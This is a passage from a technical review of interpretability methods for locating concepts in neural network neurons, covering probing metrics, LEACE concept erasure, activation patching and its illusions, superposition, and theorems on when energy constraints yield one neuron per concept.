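| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

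Both methods found a gender subspace with optimal retention, but only the LEACE subspace had low leakage. A researcher who measured only retention would have accepted either subspace as the place where BERT represents gender. Because of this redundancy, a concept may have more than one high-retention subspace, and conclusions about the shape of one may not apply to another.

The profession rows show redundancy from the other side. From the logistic-regression subspace for profession, a probe can read gender with 86.5% accuracy. Yet after removing that subspace, a probe still reads gender with an error of only 0.8%. (Retention slightly exceeds its "best possible" value because probes with fewer inputs generalised better to the test data.)

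Purity also depends on the number of dimensions. The gender subspace has only one, and a linear probe can hardly separate 28 professions along a single line, so its perfect purity score was easy to get. The same would hold for a single designated neuron, where a good linear purity score against a concept with many classes is weak evidence that the neuron contains nothing about that concept.

### Allowing for what the labels predict

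The best value for profession purity is unrealistic to expect because some professions have many more women than men, so even a perfect record of a person's profession would help predict their gender. Naowarat and colleagues acknowledge that good disentanglement is impossible when the concepts themselves are entangled. The oracle impurity score, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2023, accounts for this by including the entanglement between concepts in its reference point.

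For every pair of concepts i and j, the researcher trains a small non-linear model to predict concept j from the part of the network assigned to concept i. The result is an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These values fill a table P. The researcher then builds a second table, O, by predicting each concept from the true labels of the others. With k concepts, the score is:

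OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − Oᵢⱼ)² )

It ranges from 0, when the neurons predict one another's concepts exactly as well as the labels do, to 1.

In the Correlation layer, lamps and beds are either both present or both absent in 90% of photographs. The bed neuron predicts lamps with an AUC of 0.9, but so does the bed label, so the score is 0. Under plain exclusivity, this layer would count as leaking.

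The correction makes scores hard to compare across data sets with different correlations. Suppose the lamp neuron is replaced with 2A + B, which reveals beds perfectly. If lamps and beds are independent, the AUC for beds rises from the expected 0.5 to 1, and the score is 0.5. If they agree in 90% of photographs, the AUC rises only from 0.9 to 1, so the same defect scores 0.1. The score also counts both missing and extra information, and it considers only neurons assigned a concept, so a copy of the lamp signal in an unassigned neuron would not affect it.

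Extra information can also be spread over several neurons, with little of it in any single one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues defined a niche impurity score for this case. For each concept, they set aside its niche, the learnt concepts whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold. They then measure how well a classifier predicts the concept from the rest, and average the results over thresholds from 0 to 1. This is close to a leakage test, but it can penalise a neuron for being noisy even if it carries only its own concept. For example, a lamp neuron whose correlation with the lamp labels is 0.6 falls outside its own niche at every threshold above 0.6, and its information is then counted as leakage.

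### High accuracy for the wrong feature

All of these scores assume that a probe that predicts the labels has found the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this assumption on ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%.

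For each object, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly marked as containing it. They trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the real examples. The object never appeared in the second probe's training data, but the probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

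Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. Their design probably exaggerates the effect. They used the first probe to select the false positives, so the activations for those false positives all lie on its positive side. A second probe trained on them would point in a similar direction even if the first had mostly learnt the object.

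Their visualisations are more direct evidence. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. When the researchers instead trained probes to match the object's outline, the car probe responded to shiny metal parts. Probes that gave a feature the same weight wherever it appeared were also better aligned with their concepts.

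A neuron designated for lamps could show perfect retention and low leakage yet respond to bedside tables instead, because the two often appear together. The researcher therefore needs test pictures that break the usual associations, such as lamps in workshops and bedside tables without lamps.

### Erasing a concept from a layer

In erasure, the researcher edits the activations until no probe of a given kind can read the concept, then examines what remains. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. Convex losses include cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises.

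One direction of the proof takes two steps. A linear probe computes b + Wx from the activations x. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean:

average of Loss(b + Wx, c) over class c ≥ Loss(b + W·mean_c, c)

If all the class means equal the overall mean, the right-hand side uses the same prediction for every class, so the probe cannot do better than the best constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, the probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by adding a small weight along the difference between the means.

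The activation measure, the simplest measure of signal in equation (5), requires every other neuron's average to be the same with and without lamps. By the theorem, this holds exactly when linear probes can extract nothing about lamps from the rest of the layer. Comparing 499 pairs of averages is therefore a complete test of linear exclusivity, without training any probe.

The test still covers only linear readers, so the neuron that alternates between +1 and −1 passes. It is also limited to convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when group means are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUC. Suppose a neuron is 0 without a lamp, and with a lamp it is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But ranking photographs by the activation puts one with a lamp above one without in 90% of pairs,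 and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly.

LEACE edits the activations to meet the condition with as little change as possible. It rescales them so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated, removes the directions along which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W is now the rescaling matrix, W⁺ undoes it, P projects onto the directions to remove, and μ is the overall mean. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 directions, while an earlier method removed 360 and still left the concept partly readable.

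Correlated concepts complicate erasure, just as they complicate exclusivity. If beds and lamps usually occur together, a bed neuron has a different average activation in rooms with lamps than in rooms without them, and making those averages equal damages the bed neuron. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts requiring equal averages over all the data with requiring them separately within each group defined by the task's labels, which resembles conditioning on beds.

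### Why the guarantee weakens on new data

The theorem concerns the means of the data used to calculate the edit. In a new sample, the means will differ slightly in many directions, and a new probe can combine these small differences. The new data may also contain different classes. Naowarat and colleagues tested LEACE on data that had not been used for the edit, and it leaked in most of their tests. In the original BERT, a probe predicted gender from outside the LEACE subspace with 58.6% accuracy, against 53.5% for guessing. After BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions, the probe's accuracy was 68.5%.

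The effect was larger in speech. The researchers examined the eleventh layer of HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech, for information about phones (individual speech sounds) and speakers. They estimated subspaces from 40 speakers and ran the probes on 40 others, using the same 39 phone classes for both groups.

For phones, the LEACE subspace retained 82.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the whole layer. Leakage was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing and 85.6% for logistic regression. A random subspace of similar size retained 57.9%, so phone information is spread widely enough that moderate retention is unimpressive. The phone subspace contained almost no speaker information, and removing it barely affected speaker recognition.

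Speaker information was much harder to contain. LEACE retained 48.9% accuracy out of a possible 79.9% and leaked 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same data that they used to train the probes, leakage fell to the level of guessing, as the theorem requires, so the problem was generalisation to new speakers. When they estimated subspaces from 1,172 speakers, leakage was still 39.7% with 40 dimensions. It fell to 3.7% with 700 of the layer's 768 dimensions, but the subspace then also contained most of the phone information, and a probe could identify phones from it with about 86% accuracy.

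"Speaker identity" has no fixed list of values, so a subspace that distinguishes the speakers in one group may not distinguish those in another. A small group of designated neurons might pass every test on the training speakers, yet later layers could still identify new speakers from the layer's other neurons.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Erasure can also show whether a network depends on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers predict missing words. The edits barely changed predictions up to layer 8 and worsened them most at layer 11. Previous studies had found that linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where removing it affects predictions most.

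They also erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses part of speech, but the size of the effect also depends on how much else the edit damages. With SAL, an eraser that ignores correlations between features, the loss rose to 3.24, and someone who had used only SAL would have attributed the additional damage to part of speech.

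### Swapping activations

To intervene on a designated neuron, researchers usually replace its activation instead of erasing it, a procedure called activation patching or an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, store the neuron's activation, and then run the network on another input with the stored activation substituted in. This gives the neuron a value it produces for a real input. If the output changes as though the concept had changed, the network uses the neuron for that concept.

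*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from such swaps. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Language models suit this design because each prompt can test a single attribute. In the paper's example, the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the candidate "continent" feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. If the prompt is about the language that people in Paris speak, the same swap should leave the answer as French.

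The Cause score is the fraction of swaps that change the target attribute to its new value. The Isolate score is the fraction that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the average of these two scores. In the report's terms, Cause tests whether the designated part drives the output for its concept, and Isolate is a causal test of purity.

On Llama2-7B, the best method, which searched for a linear subspace that satisfied both tests, scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen during training. Selecting a set of individual neurons with the same two objectives scored 53.7%, and replacing the whole activation vector scored 40.5%. A feature with no effect on the output would score about 50%, because it would fail every Cause test and pass every Isolate test, so the set of neurons did only slightly better than a feature that does nothing. These results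 come from one model trained without the disentanglement constraint, so they are little evidence of what training with the constraint could achieve.

Huang and colleagues found pairs of attributes that no supervised method could separate, such as a city's country and language, or its latitude and longitude. Language and continent were separable. Some failures may be due more to how the facts are related than to how the model represents them. A country determines its continent, so the Isolate test for "country" requires a model to place a city in Japan and still answer that it is in Europe. A model that works out the continent from the country would fail, even if one neuron carried the country perfectly. The researchers note that the inseparable pairs show something about how the model organises its knowledge.

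Cause and Isolate do not test exclusivity. To test the causal version of equation (5), the researcher also has to swap the whole layer and check that this has the same effect on the concept as swapping the lamp neuron alone. A further test is to swap everything in the layer except the lamp neuron, which should leave the network's use of lamps unchanged. If it doesn't, another part of the layer can drive the output. A swap that has no effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, because other components that are normally inactive may compensate when it changes.

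### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing activations along a chosen direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. If v is the direction, with length 1, the swap adds to the original activation the difference between the two inputs along v:

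new activation = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

In a layer of two neurons, the first might be 1 for rooms with lamps and 0 for other rooms, but be ignored by later layers. The second might always be 0, though later layers would respond to it as a lamp if it rose. Neither neuron carries lamp information to the output, and swapping the whole layer's activations between photographs doesn't change the output. But swapping only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes, from a lamp photograph (1, 0) into a photograph without a lamp (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron has risen, so the network behaves as though it had detected a lamp.

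The mixture combined the first neuron's correlation with lamps and the second neuron's influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that such combinations are common in the MLP layers of language models. These layers use a matrix to compress a long list of activations into a shorter one, so changes along many directions don't affect the output. A search that optimises only for the effect of the swap can easily combine one of these directions with a dormant one.

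Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer gave −8% on the same scale. They also linked the illusion to edits of single facts in language models. Such an edit can succeed at a layer that does not store the fact, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

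Researchers disagree about how to interpret these effects. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace swaps altogether, and in the same task they found another direction whose role they confirmed with further experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that swapping this direction also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at that location, so such a mismatch alone doesn't distinguish illusions from real mechanisms. It also cites Wu and co-authors' reply that the effects of dormant pathways can still be meaningful. A swap can activate a dormant pathway even when the edit is no larger than natural differences between inputs, so checking the edit's size doesn't settle the question.

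Choosing a neuron before the test avoids the simplest form of the illusion. Swapping either neuron in the example alone changes nothing, since the first has no influence and the second never varies. But two neurons may both respond to lamps and have opposite effects that normally cancel. Swapping one then changes the output, though swapping the whole layer does not. This case would pass on the Cause score alone, but Equation (5) detects it by comparing the neuron with the whole layer.

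### How flexible the map may be

Swapping along a direction allows more freedom than swapping a neuron, because the researcher can rotate the latent space before choosing what to replace. A more general method passes the whole layer through a reversible function, called an alignment map. It then replaces some of the new coordinates and converts the result back into activations. If the outputs change as some simple algorithm predicts, researchers call that algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

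This claim becomes almost empty when the map can be any function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Like the neuron that numbers the photographs, a sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from its activations and supply whatever variables the algorithm needs, even if the network has none of the algorithm's structure.

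In their experiments on the same name-completion task, non-linear maps predicted the effects of swaps with 100% accuracy in language models with random, untrained weights. Maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. Earlier work on another task, judging whether pairs of objects match, had found that the first layer was the easiest to align, but that pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

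The theorem does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the network represents its concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are not represented this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be. The problem is worse for interventions than for the powerful probes that co-author Tiago Pimentel recommended in 2020, because a powerful map achieved perfect scores on networks that had learnt nothing, whereas a powerful probe cannot extract information that the activations lack.

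Requiring one neuron per concept removes this freedom from the swap, because the researcher chooses the coordinate in advance and uses no map. A network that carries a concept cleanly in some other form can fail this test, but a random network is very unlikely to pass it. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed.

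## When one neuron per concept is possible: mathematical results

A layer can give each concept its own neuron only if it has at least as many neurons as concepts. Ordinary networks avoid this limit by letting concepts share neurons. The mathematics of sharing shows what a designer gives up by forbidding it.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how features share neurons in a network small enough to analyse completely. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a person could name it. Each feature has an arrow in the latent space, and the layer's activations are the sum of the arrows of the features present. A layer with m neurons can have at most m arrows at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their arrows can't be at right angles, and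 the layer is in superposition.

The toy model compresses n features, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the arrow for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered features, weighted by each feature's importance.

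With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were absent. When they were always present, the model represented the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and did not represent the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

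The simplest case is two features represented by opposite directions on one neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation is +1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. We read the first feature as the activation and the second as its negative. When only one feature is present, the reading for the other is −1, which ReLU sets to 0. The arrangement fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0, the same as when neither is present.

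This failure is unlikely when features are rare. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the neuron represents only the first feature, the model's best guess for the second is its average, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If the two share the neuron, the model gets both wrong whenever they occur together, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.09 to 0.02, but at p = 0.5 it raises the error from 0.25 to 0.5.

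In the pentagon, a feature at full strength gives readings of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. But when two features that aren't neighbours are both present, each has a reading of 0.19 before the bias, and the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs, compared with 26% when each is absent 80% of the time.

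Elhage and colleagues derived the same trade-off from the training loss. When a single feature is present at full strength, the loss is:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Here I is a feature's importance. The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second is the interference between features. Without ReLU, negative overlaps would add to the interference just as positive ones do, and representing more than m features would never reduce the loss. With ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present. The best arrangement also changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies, so a feature may go from having its own dimension to sharing one.

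Later work used the same framework. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a different toy model and found a similar pattern in when features share neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap but the model still leaves some out, from full representation, in which it represents all of them.

Sharing doesn't necessarily violate equation (5). Take the layer with two pairs of opposite arrows, place each pair along a neuron's axis, and let the four features be independent. All the layer's information about the first feature is then in one neuron, and the other neuron carries none of it. The designated neuron is sufficient and exclusive for each of four features, although there are only two neurons. Only purity fails, because each neuron also carries information about a second feature. The count of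 neurons therefore limits how many concepts can have a pure neuron each, and a designer who imposes equation (5) alone has not ruled out sharing. (This layout needs neurons that can be negative, which a ReLU neuron cannot.)

Nothing in the toy model makes features line up with neurons, either. Rotating every arrow by the same angle leaves WᵀW, and therefore the output, unchanged, so a pentagon works equally well in any orientation. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a "privileged basis" when something about its design, such as an activation function applied to each neuron separately, makes the neurons' axes special. They consider this necessary for asking whether individual neurons have meanings, but not a guarantee that they do.

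### The cost of computing without sharing

In one definition Elhage and colleagues consider, a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, features can always have separate neurons if the network is large enough, and the open question is how large it has to be. The toy model does not answer this question because it only stores and recovers features, while a real layer also has to compute new features from old ones.

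*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines a task in which a layer receives m yes-or-no features and must determine, for every pair, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are 1. With a neuron for each pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are present. To check for a lamp and a bed, the next layer averages all the neurons whose subsets include both. Some of these neurons also respond to other combinations, such as a lamp and a curtain. But few of the averaged subsets include a curtain, so the false responses have little effect on the average. This works only if few features are present at once.

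When each input feature has its own neuron, the number of neurons this method needs grows only as a power of log m. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the growth rate is m^(2/3) in the abstract and √m in the paper's second theorem, both ignoring logarithmic factors. These results apply to very large m. The proof sketch for the simpler case uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸, which for 1,000 features is about 5 million neurons before any allowance for accuracy, ten times as many as giving each pair its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear reader can approximately recover all the pairs from a wide enough layer with random weights, so shared computation is available before training starts.

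*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to give a lower bound on how many neurons a network needs when features share them. Suppose one architecture must be able to rearrange a million features into any order, depending on its weights. Each of the 1,000,000! orders needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18 million. A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² weights. At one bit per weight, n must be at least about 4,300, and using more bits per weight lowers this minimum by a constant factor.

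In general, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons for the problems they studied, even if the network is allowed some errors. They also constructed a network that computes any set of m′ pairs without error, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. A layer of n neurons can thus compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas one that gives each feature its own neuron computes n. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

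Adler and Shavit's bound and Hänni and colleagues' construction count different things, which is why the bound seems to require more neurons for all pairs of m features than the construction uses. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to deliver each output in its assigned place, so its weights have to specify the places. Hänni and colleagues leave that to whatever reads the network's output, whose weights they don't count.

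The bounds are good evidence that a network with a neuron for every feature would have to be much larger, but they are not evidence that trained networks come near the limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy network on the same pairs task that did not approach the limit, partly because the experiment restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of weights. The reduction in size also depends on sparsity. If as many as v features can be present at once, the size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor of v·2ᵛ·log m. For v = 10, v·2ᵛ alone is about 10,000.

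Equation (5), though, requires a neuron only for each concept a researcher has chosen. The researcher could reserve 50 of 500 neurons for these concepts and let all other features share the remaining 450. If capacity grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, this reduces capacity by about a fifth. The 450 shared neurons remain as hard to interpret as before.

### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

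Making the layer wider than the number of features may not solve the problem. In 2024, Lecomte and co-authors showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons, which respond to a set of unrelated features, can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

The cause is chance at the start of training. With random initial weights, one neuron may respond more strongly than any other neuron to two unrelated features, such as lamps and curtains. Training tends to strengthen the responses a neuron already has. Regularisation or noise that favours few active neurons can then concentrate each feature in the neuron where it started strongest, which leaves both features in the same neuron.

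A rough calculation shows how often this might happen. If each of n features starts out strongest in a randomly chosen one of m neurons, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 features in a layer of 500 neurons would produce about 10 coincidences on average, and a layer of 5,000 neurons would still produce about one. Not every coincidence survives training. Two features that push the neuron in the same direction interfere with each other from the start, but two that push it in opposite directions form an opposite pair like those in the toy model and interfere only when both occur together. Opposite pairs should therefore last longest when their features rarely occur together in the training data.

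*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the result covers simplified settings and observations in trained models. It also cautions that finding a mixed neuron does not show why it is mixed. The cause matters to the designer because it determines the remedy. If the layer is too narrow, widening it helps, but if the mixture is an accident of initialisation, the layer needs some pressure during training that separates features.

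### Non-negative activity and low energy

Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these two constraints are enough to make each neuron respond to a single factor.

Their first theorem concerns k independent factors e₁ to eₖ, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The neurons are linear functions of the factors, z = Me + b, and the layer's energy is the average of the sum of their squared activations. No activation may be negative, and the neurons' variances must add up to a fixed amount C, which prevents the layer from minimizing energy by setting every activation to zero. Under these conditions, in every layer with the lowest possible energy, each neuron depends on at most one factor.

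The reason is that a neuron that mixes factors needs a larger bias to stay non-negative. Let lamp brightness e₁ and bed size e₂ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A pure layer has the neurons e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where each bias is just large enough to cancel the lowest value of its factor. Rotating the code gives neurons that carry 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, and leaves the total variance unchanged. Because the factors are independent, the dimmest lamp can occur with the largest bed, which lowers the first neuron's sum to −1.4. The second neuron's sum also falls to −1.4 when both factors are at their lowest. Each neuron therefore needs a bias of 1.4 instead of 1.

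A neuron's energy is its variance plus the square of its mean, which here equals its bias. The variances add up to 2/3 in both layers. The biases add 2 in the pure layer, for a total of 2.67, and 3.92 in the mixed layer, for a total of 4.59. In general, the smallest bias that keeps neuron j non-negative is a·Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|, and squaring it produces a term for every pair of factors in the neuron:

Energy = (1 + a²/σ²)·C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

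The first part is fixed. The second is zero exactly when no neuron has non-zero weights on two factors.

The variance condition doesn't ensure that every factor gets a neuron. A layer could reach the minimum by devoting all its variance to lamp brightness and ignoring the bed. The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues rules this out by requiring the layer to predict data exactly. The data are a linear mixture of the factors, x = De, where D has perpendicular columns of equal length. The prediction is also linear, and the sum of its squared weights is fixed. The lowest-energy layers then represent every factor, with at most one factor per neuron, even though the network receives only the mixtures.

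The theorems still allow several neurons to represent one factor. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, use the same energy as the original, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The theorems therefore guarantee purity but permit leakage, which is almost the reverse of equation (5). As in the Copy layer, any one of the four copies satisfies equation (5) as measured by mutual information.

The published version of the second theorem did not assume that the neurons are linear functions of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in its proof, and a correction by Whittington and colleagues includes a counterexample. The counterexample rotates the two factors to get u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four ReLU neurons then output the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. At most one neuron of each opposite pair is active at a time, so no neuron needs a bias. Every neuron mixes both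 factors, yet the layer's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with weights of the same size.

They also proved that 2/3 is the minimum energy for any layer under these conditions. Splitting e₁ and e₂ directly into positive and negative parts also gives 2/3, so in this example pure neurons no longer use less energy than mixed ones. Since ReLU layers can split variables in this way, the theorem does not cover the networks people normally train, and the evidence for those networks comes from experiments.

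The experiments of Whittington and colleagues are encouraging but artificial. They trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors. The neurons separated the factors only when training penalised all three of activity, weights and negative activations. Deep ReLU networks with the same penalties separated the factors in every layer, but when the inputs were a non-linear function of the factors, only the later layers did so. Penalties that encourage sparse activity did not have the same effect.

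The theorems also do not show that training will find the layer with the lowest energy. Mixtures that arise by accident at initialisation may persist even if a lower-energy layer without them exists.

### Why combinations matter more than independence

Independence is a strong assumption for beds and lamps. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an exact condition for linear layers with more neurons than factors. The result assumes that the factors can be recovered perfectly from the layer by a linear map, and that training minimises the layer's activity and weights.

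The bias again explains the result. For two uncorrelated factors with mean 0, let b be the bias of a neuron that mixes them, and b′ and b″ the biases of two pure neurons that could replace it. Mixing uses less energy when:

b² < b′² + b″²

Suppose both factors range from −1 to 1 and the mixed neuron adds them. If both are sometimes −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2. Its squared bias is then 4, which is more than the total of 1 + 1 for two separate neurons. Now suppose the data contain only the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The factors have the same range and are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed neuron now needs a bias of only 1, and its squared bias of 1 is less than the separate neurons' total of 2.

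What matters is therefore whether extreme values occur together. The full condition applies to any number of factors, including correlated ones. Centre each factor s on zero and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Then every neuron in the optimal layer is pure if and only if, for every combination of weights w that mixes factors:

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

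The minima are over the training data, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two factors. A simpler sufficient condition for the optimal neurons to be pure is that every combination of extreme values occurs somewhere in the data.

For yes-or-no concepts, the extremes are presence and absence. Suppose lamps and beds are both present or both absent in 90% of photographs, and the rest include some rooms with only a lamp and some with only a bed. All four combinations occur, so the strong correlation does not prevent pure neurons. Now suppose instead that a third of the rooms have both, a third have only a bed, and a third have neither, so no room has only a lamp. The combination "bed minus lamp" violates the condition, since the left side is −1/9 and the right side is 2/9. This combination is 1 for a room with only a bed and 0 for every other room, so a neuron can carry it without any bias. In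 this case, the optimal layer contains mixed neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues built a data set in which removing a single point changed the optimal layer from pure to mixed. In their simulations, though, the amount of mixing increased with how badly the data violated the condition, so one unusual photograph need not reorganise a network. They also found that a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict which data sets would produce mixed neurons.

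They then trained ReLU networks on images with a single lit pixel to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in the region it was. When region and position were independent, each hidden neuron specialised in one of them, provided that training also penalised activity and weights. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position from the data caused strong mixing within neurons, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left every combination possible caused less mixing than removing the extreme combinations. They measured mixing with mutual information conditioned on the other factor, the same correction that equation (5) needs for correlated concepts.

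Before training, a designer can therefore look for combinations of concepts that never occur in the data and add examples of them. A few photographs of lamps in rooms without beds may help more than reducing the overall correlation between lamps and beds. However, the evidence for this in non-linear networks comes from small tasks and depends on the energy penalties.

### Why unlabelled data cannot pick the axes

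Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues may seem to contradict this, because it shows that a network can find the factors from mixtures alone. Gaussian factors, which follow the bell curve, show why such assumptions are necessary.

Suppose lamp brightness z₁ and bed size z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is:

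p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many rooms forms a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u and v each have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero. Since u and v are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are independent. So u and v have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

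Let g be the process that turns brightness and size into a photograph. A second process could rotate u and v back to brightness and size, then apply g. It would produce the same photographs with the same frequencies, but its independent factors would be "bright lamp and large bed" and "bright lamp and small bed". A person would prefer the original factors, but an algorithm cannot pick them out from the photographs alone.

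A rotation does not work for every distribution. If both factors are uniform, the plot is a square, and a rotated square looks different. Classical methods such as independent component analysis can use this difference to recover uniform factors that were mixed linearly. But photographs are not linear mixtures, and the theorem allows non-linear transformations. One can stretch each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and compress each result back into a uniform variable. The new factors are also independent and uniform, and each depends on both of the old ones. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density.

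Non-negativity and low energy are the kind of assumptions the proof requires. They make the neurons' axes special because a square aligned with the axes can sit closer to zero than a rotated one without any activation becoming negative. The energy theorem also requires the data to be linear mixtures of factors with a bounded range. This excludes Gaussian factors, which have no lowest value, so no finite bias would keep a linear neuron non-negative.

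Most methods that Locatello and colleagues tested relied on a different assumption. They were versions of the variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a distribution over a few latent variables and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from a sample. The best-known version, β-VAE, minimises:

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The KL term measures how far the encoded distribution q departs from a fixed distribution p, in which the latent variables are independent. A larger β limits how much information the code can carry about each image and pushes the variables more strongly toward independence. The Gaussian example shows that independent variables need not be the original factors.

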